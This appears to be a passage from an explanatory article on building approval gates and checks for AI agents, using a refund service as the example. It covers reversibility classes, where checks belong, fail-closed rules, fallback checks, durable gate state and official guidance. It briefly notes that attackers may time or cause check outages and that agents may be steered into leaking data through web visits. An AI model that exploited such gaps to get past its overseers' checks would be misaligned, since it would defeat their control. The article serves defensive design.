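A tool call that matches no entry goes in the strictest class. This is a safe default, but the suggested policies are too strict for many businesses. Any message deliberately sent to an outsider counts as irreversible, so the shop would apparently need approval for every reply to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity. A company needs both, because a reply can be irreversible but harmless.

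An undo can also cause damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else later changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work in all four test files. Merging the versions preserved the later work, but the software left the conflict unresolved when both edits affected the same line. A company that relies on undoing mistakes therefore needs to test the undo after other people or agents have continued working.

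Assigning the classes takes judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only half of these ratings matched the original labels. Most of the rest were stricter. The classes also didn't reduce interruptions. Across 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, a gate using them would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. The gate would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could link to a specific action, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. This entire advantage came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak.

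### Check the plan, the action or the result

A check should run after the facts it needs are available and before the loss it is meant to prevent. A check on a refund amount, for example, should run between the order lookup and the payment. For complex plans, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan, which may be more productive than only approving or rejecting it.

Checking more often doesn't necessarily improve results. In coding tests, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) checked 4% of an agent's steps, all near the end of the task. The agent solved 76.6% of tasks, at 1.29 times the baseline cost. Checking every fifth step covered 21% of steps, but the agent solved only 75.0% of tasks. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to make the additional checks.

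As with JevAct, code should check facts and leave judgement to a model or a person. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Using a model to compare the dates wastes time and tokens, while code that only looks for the word "conflict" would approve disclosures that nobody had properly assessed.

### When the check itself breaks

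Whether a system should fail closed or fail open when a check is unavailable depends on the cost of waiting. Let $H$ be the cost of holding one action until the check is working again. Failing closed is cheaper when

$$p\,L > H$$

If 1% of refunds are wrong and each wrong one loses $80, letting a refund through unchecked costs $0.80 on average. If a short delay costs $0.50, the shop should hold the refund. For an internal note where a mistake costs $2, the average loss at the same error rate is only $0.02, so work should continue. But an attacker may wait for an outage or cause one, so violations become more likely while the check is down. Payments should therefore normally fail closed, meaning they stop when the check is unavailable, even if past violations were rare.

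A third option, often available, is to use another check. *Multi-agent orchestration*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends listing substitutes for each critical agent in the order they should be tried, and recording how much quality is lost with each. If the model that examines customers' photos is unavailable, the shop could try a second model and then a member of staff. AWS warns that teams often set up substitutes but never test them, so they discover gaps only during a real failure.

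A control point also has to store its decisions so that they survive a crash. In the refund service, it needs to keep each customer's running total, the number of attempts, pending approvals and payment identifiers. If it kept these only in temporary memory, a restart would reset the totals to zero and customers could receive refunds above the limit.

The gate reserves the money before each payment, so a crash partway through leaves a saved reservation with no recorded outcome. After restarting, the gate can look up the payment's identifier with the payment service to check whether the payment went through.

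AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* gives similar advice about the control plane, the software that assigns and tracks agents' work. It recommends keeping backup copies of this software, saving progress, practicing recovery regularly, and having agents finish work already under way during a brief outage. Continuing through an outage is sensible for an order lookup, but a payment still has to wait if the outage affects the gate.

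### A design for the refund service

A fixed program can run the lookup, the fraud check and the payment in that order, so the service doesn't need a plan check. The table lists the other checks. The delays are rough estimates that assume no queue has formed.

| Step | Check | Who decides | Added delay | If the check is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer makes a claim | The customer owns the order, and it contains the selected item | Code | Under 1 s | Ask the customer to try again later |
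| Order lookup | The reply includes the item's price and delivery date | Code | Under 1 s | Retry once, then send the case to staff |
| Damage assessment | The photo and complaint support the claim | Language model, with staff for doubtful cases | About 10 s | Try another model, then staff |
| Refunds taking the customer's total above $200 | The full case, with the consequence of approval stated | Staff | Minutes to hours | Hold the refund |
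| Payment | Item price, 30-day limit, customer's running total, any open bank dispute and any required approval | Code | Under 1 s | Hold the refund |
| Reply to customer | The amount matches the payment record, and the personal details match the customer's | Code | Under 1 s | Send a standard message without personal details |
| Case notes | Weekly review of a random sample | Staff | None | Continue and review later |
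| End of day | The gate's log matches the payment service's records | Code, with staff for mismatches | None | Alert staff and repeat the comparison |

For order 4471, the claim form specifies which item's price the lookup worker should return, and the payment gate blocks the $180 refund if a worker still proposes it. The damage assessment is the slowest check, at about 10 seconds. The design would still not catch a customer who sent a convincing photo of someone else's broken headphones.

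The cost rule can help set the amount above which staff review a refund. Suppose 0.5% of refunds are still wrong after the automatic checks. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people given the best kind of request took 33 seconds, caught about 76% of unsafe actions and refused 14% of safe ones. At $30 an hour for staff and $5 per false rejection, a review costs about $0.98. It saves about $0.30 on an $80 refund, so reviewing that refund isn't worthwhile. The break-even amount is about $260, fairly close to the shop's $200 limit. Delay to customers would raise the break-even amount, and a higher rate of wrong refunds would lower it.

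### What official and engineering guidance asks for

AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* recommends a separate agent, called an arbiter, to settle conflicts between other agents. The arbiter acts only when another agent sends it a request, because routing every interaction through it would create a bottleneck. Its rules are kept in a separate store, so staff can change them without redeploying the arbiter. Cases it can't resolve go to people.

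In IMDA's example of a conflict that an arbiter could handle, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. But an arbiter can't replace a validator or a gate. In the original refund example, no agent disputed the $180, so none would have called an arbiter.

The Singapore framework covers more of the design process. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January, and IMDA updated it in May and June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework recommends that companies assess the likelihood and impact of each risk, including whether the agent's actions are reversible.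 It recommends rules built into the system over instructions in a prompt, especially for high-risk actions. It also suggests refusing actions by default when the approval system fails or no approval policy covers a new action.

The framework suggests human approval at important points and gives payments as an example of an irreversible action. It also describes a more autonomous arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The shop's design follows this arrangement. To detect careless approval, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, so the shop would learn more by occasionally including a request it knows is wrong.

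One of the framework's case studies shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review was practical:

- **60% of requests**, such as password resets and requests for access, have no engineer in the loop. The user confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer later audits a sample.
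- **30%**, such as repairs to connections between systems, need an engineer's approval.
- **10%**, such as security changes, are closed to the agent.

Dayos treats everything in the largest group as fully reversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi classify access changes as hard to recover from. Their caution seems justified, because an administrator can withdraw access that an agent granted by mistake, but by then someone may have read the files.

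The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires this oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. For an agent that makes payments, a safe stop would require a reliable record of which payments had gone through. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, but at least two qualified people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

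The EU has postponed these duties through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The oversight duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among these areas. The duty will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before those dates generally come under the duty only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A group of agents that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary refund service probably would not.
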